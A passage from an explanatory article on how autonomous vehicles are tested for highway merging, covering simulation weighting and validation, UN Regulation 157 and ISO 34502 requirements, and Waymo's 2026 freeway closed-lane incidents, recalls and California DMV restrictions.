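| Contested | 40% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Very tight | 40% | 0.1% | 2% |

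The AV collides in 0.84% of the test merges. Weighted by how often each condition occurs on the road, its rate is about 5 collisions per 100,000 merges. If very tight merges actually make up 0.3% of traffic, the same AV's rate rises to about 9 per 100,000.

The rarest conditions can therefore matter most, and their frequency is the hardest to estimate. A recording of 1,000 merges would contain one very tight merge on average, but more than a third of such recordings would contain none.

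Even a perfect count of human merges might not give the right weights, because an AV's driving partly determines its starting conditions. If it drives up the ramp more slowly than people do, it will face larger speed differences than those in recordings of human drivers.

The simulated drivers also have to respond realistically to this AV, and the software and sensing in the test have to match those on the road. In the earlier example, an AV that stopped at the end of the ramp needed about 225 metres of clear road behind it. The AV can wait for such a gap and merge safely in a simulator that gives it every vehicle's exact position. If its real sensors reliably detect cars only up to 150 metres away, it could merge in front of a car it hasn't detected and cause a crash. A software update can also change how the AV merges, so a pass applies only to the version tested.

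Developers check a simulation by recreating merges that an AV has made on a road or test track and comparing the simulated merges with the real ones. They can also feed recorded sensor data to the AV's software to see whether it detects the vehicles that the simulation assumes it will. The European Union, in its approval rules, and the United Nations, in its guidelines, ask manufacturers to validate their simulation tools against physical tests.

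A stronger check is to predict, before driving on the road, how often a common event will occur there. If a simulation predicts that the highway driver will brake harder than 3 m/s² in 1% of merges, then 2,000 merges with a safety driver on board should produce about 20 cases. If there are 45, the simulation is almost certainly wrong, and the developer has learned this without a crash. If there are about 20, the simulation is probably right about hard braking, but it could still be wrong about the much rarer merges that end in a collision.

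### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a human remains available to take over. The first version, from 2020, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

The regulation requires the AV to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in if:

time to collision > speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

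The 6 m/s² is the braking expected of the AV under the rule, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. The limit applies only if the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

Guidance attached to the regulation also uses a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark for which crashes an AV should be able to prevent. Once another car has drifted further than normal from the centre of its lane, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger. The driver's own car starts to slow 0.75 seconds later and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

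At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the car starts to slow, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and by 3.9 metres at full braking, so the model driver needs a gap of about 21 metres. The AV's limit of 11.8 metres applies later in the manoeuvre. The gap shrinks by 7.2 metres in 0.72 seconds, and adding this to the limit gives 19 metres, so the two requirements are similar.

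This benchmark describes an emergency response. The model driver does not ease off the accelerator when a car appears on the ramp, move over to make room or try to predict the other driver's intentions. An AV could match it and still be difficult for human drivers to deal with in an ordinary merge.

When the AV changes lanes, it must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the remaining gap must be at least the distance the AV covers in one second. Suppose an AV changes lanes at 22 m/s in front of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 10.7 metres before the car slows to the AV's speed, and the AV covers 22 metres in one second. The AV therefore needs a gap of about 33 metres, plus the amount the gap shrinks while the other driver reacts.

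ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, is a framework for choosing test scenarios for automated driving on highways. It combines the type of road, including merging zones, with what the AV and the surrounding vehicles do. It also separates dangers caused by other traffic from those caused by poor sensing or loss of vehicle control. Developers can use it to check that they have not left out an obvious kind of merge, but it does not set a fixed pass mark for merging.

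The UN has since drafted broader requirements for automated driving systems, which also cover vehicles with no driver. These requirements depend less on fixed numerical tests. The manufacturer has to make a safety case, and assessors combine an audit of the company with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

None of these texts includes a specific test of whether an AV and a human driver can work out who goes first. The cut-in rule assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed, so an AV that brakes hard for every car on a ramp could satisfy it. The lane-change rule limits how much the AV may require of others, so an AV that waits at the end of the ramp for a very large gap could satisfy that too. A test of negotiation would need another driver who adapts, and limits on how long the merge takes and how much of the adjusting that driver has to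 do.

### Driverless rides on American freeways

The United States does not use the UN's approval system, and California requires its own permits for driverless vehicles on its roads. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo later added Miami and Austin.

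The first known problems with closed lanes came the following spring. Waymo describes them in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal safety regulator. On 11 and 19 April, its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

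Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when the AV might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

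The fix did not last. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280.

In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back all lanes so that crews can clear the road ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a Waymo robotaxi approaching a line of cars stopped this way. It edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the robotaxi eventually returned to the queue. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

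On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department called the company's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its vehicles kept entering construction zones. After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

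Waymo then filed two more recalls, on 19 November according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes. The other covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and follows a collision in which something briefly blocked the AV's view of an officer. Waymo had already finished the software update for the intersection problem on 6 November.

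The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its robotaxis off freeways in the meantime. The California DMV wants proof that they can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the state's freeways, and it has given no timetable.

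Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. But eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe, because they are compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. The reports also omit the number of freeway trips in that period, so they don't establish how often an AV entered a closed lane per trip or per mile.

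The company also says that its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Those figures are a reason to take its driving seriously, but they cover all its rider-only miles, with no separate crash rate for freeways or merges.

### What a two-vehicle test would have missed

In a basic merging test, the lane is open and the AV only has to decide when to enter it. The Phoenix vehicles made their mistake before that decision, when they used ramps they should have avoided. An AV that negotiates perfectly with highway drivers could still make that mistake.

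In its filing, Waymo attributes the events in May to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. A test with one other vehicle can reveal the second fault only if it also includes something else to avoid. For example, an AV might move into a coned-off lane to get away from a slow truck. If it kept a large gap and nobody braked or crashed, the move would count as a success on the usual merging measures.

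The traffic break is an even clearer example. An AV does well in a merging test if it promptly moves into an opening. On Interstate 280, the opening was there only because police were holding traffic back, and the right response was to stay behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes how patrol cars zigzag slowly across every lane during a traffic break. He had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he guessed what the officers wanted and slowed down.

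Adding vehicles would help with some of these problems. Kusano and colleagues divide complicated events into a chain of conflicts, each with exactly two participants, one of which can be an object such as a barrier. In their example, one vehicle enters the road, a second brakes for it and a third brakes for the second. This works well for a merge that causes trouble further back. It is less suited to a traffic break, where a patrol officer uses the car's movements to direct everyone on the road, including drivers who are not about to collide with anything.

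Closed lanes and merging also overlap as problems, because a lane closure forces drivers to merge where there may be no ramp. A passenger in one of the May incidents told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". One account cannot show what the software was doing, but it suggests a useful test. Researchers could end the merging lane with a line of cones instead of a painted taper, put a slow truck in the next lane and see whether the AV still merges in time. They could then add a patrol car that blocks an otherwise acceptable gap.

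Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, AVs must stay out of any area that officials have closed electronically during an emergency, and any AV already inside must leave. The rule could keep AVs away from a long closure even if they do not recognise the cones. It would help less when officers start a traffic break at short notice, unless they have time to send the electronic order first.

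None of Waymo's recalls resulted from a failure to agree with another driver about who goes first. That is mildly encouraging after a year that included long periods of freeway service, but recalls are a poor way to find such failures, because a driver who brakes hard for a merging robotaxi and avoids a crash may never report it. Comparing how hard drivers brake behind Waymo's merging cars with how hard they brake behind human-driven cars at the same ramps would provide much better evidence.
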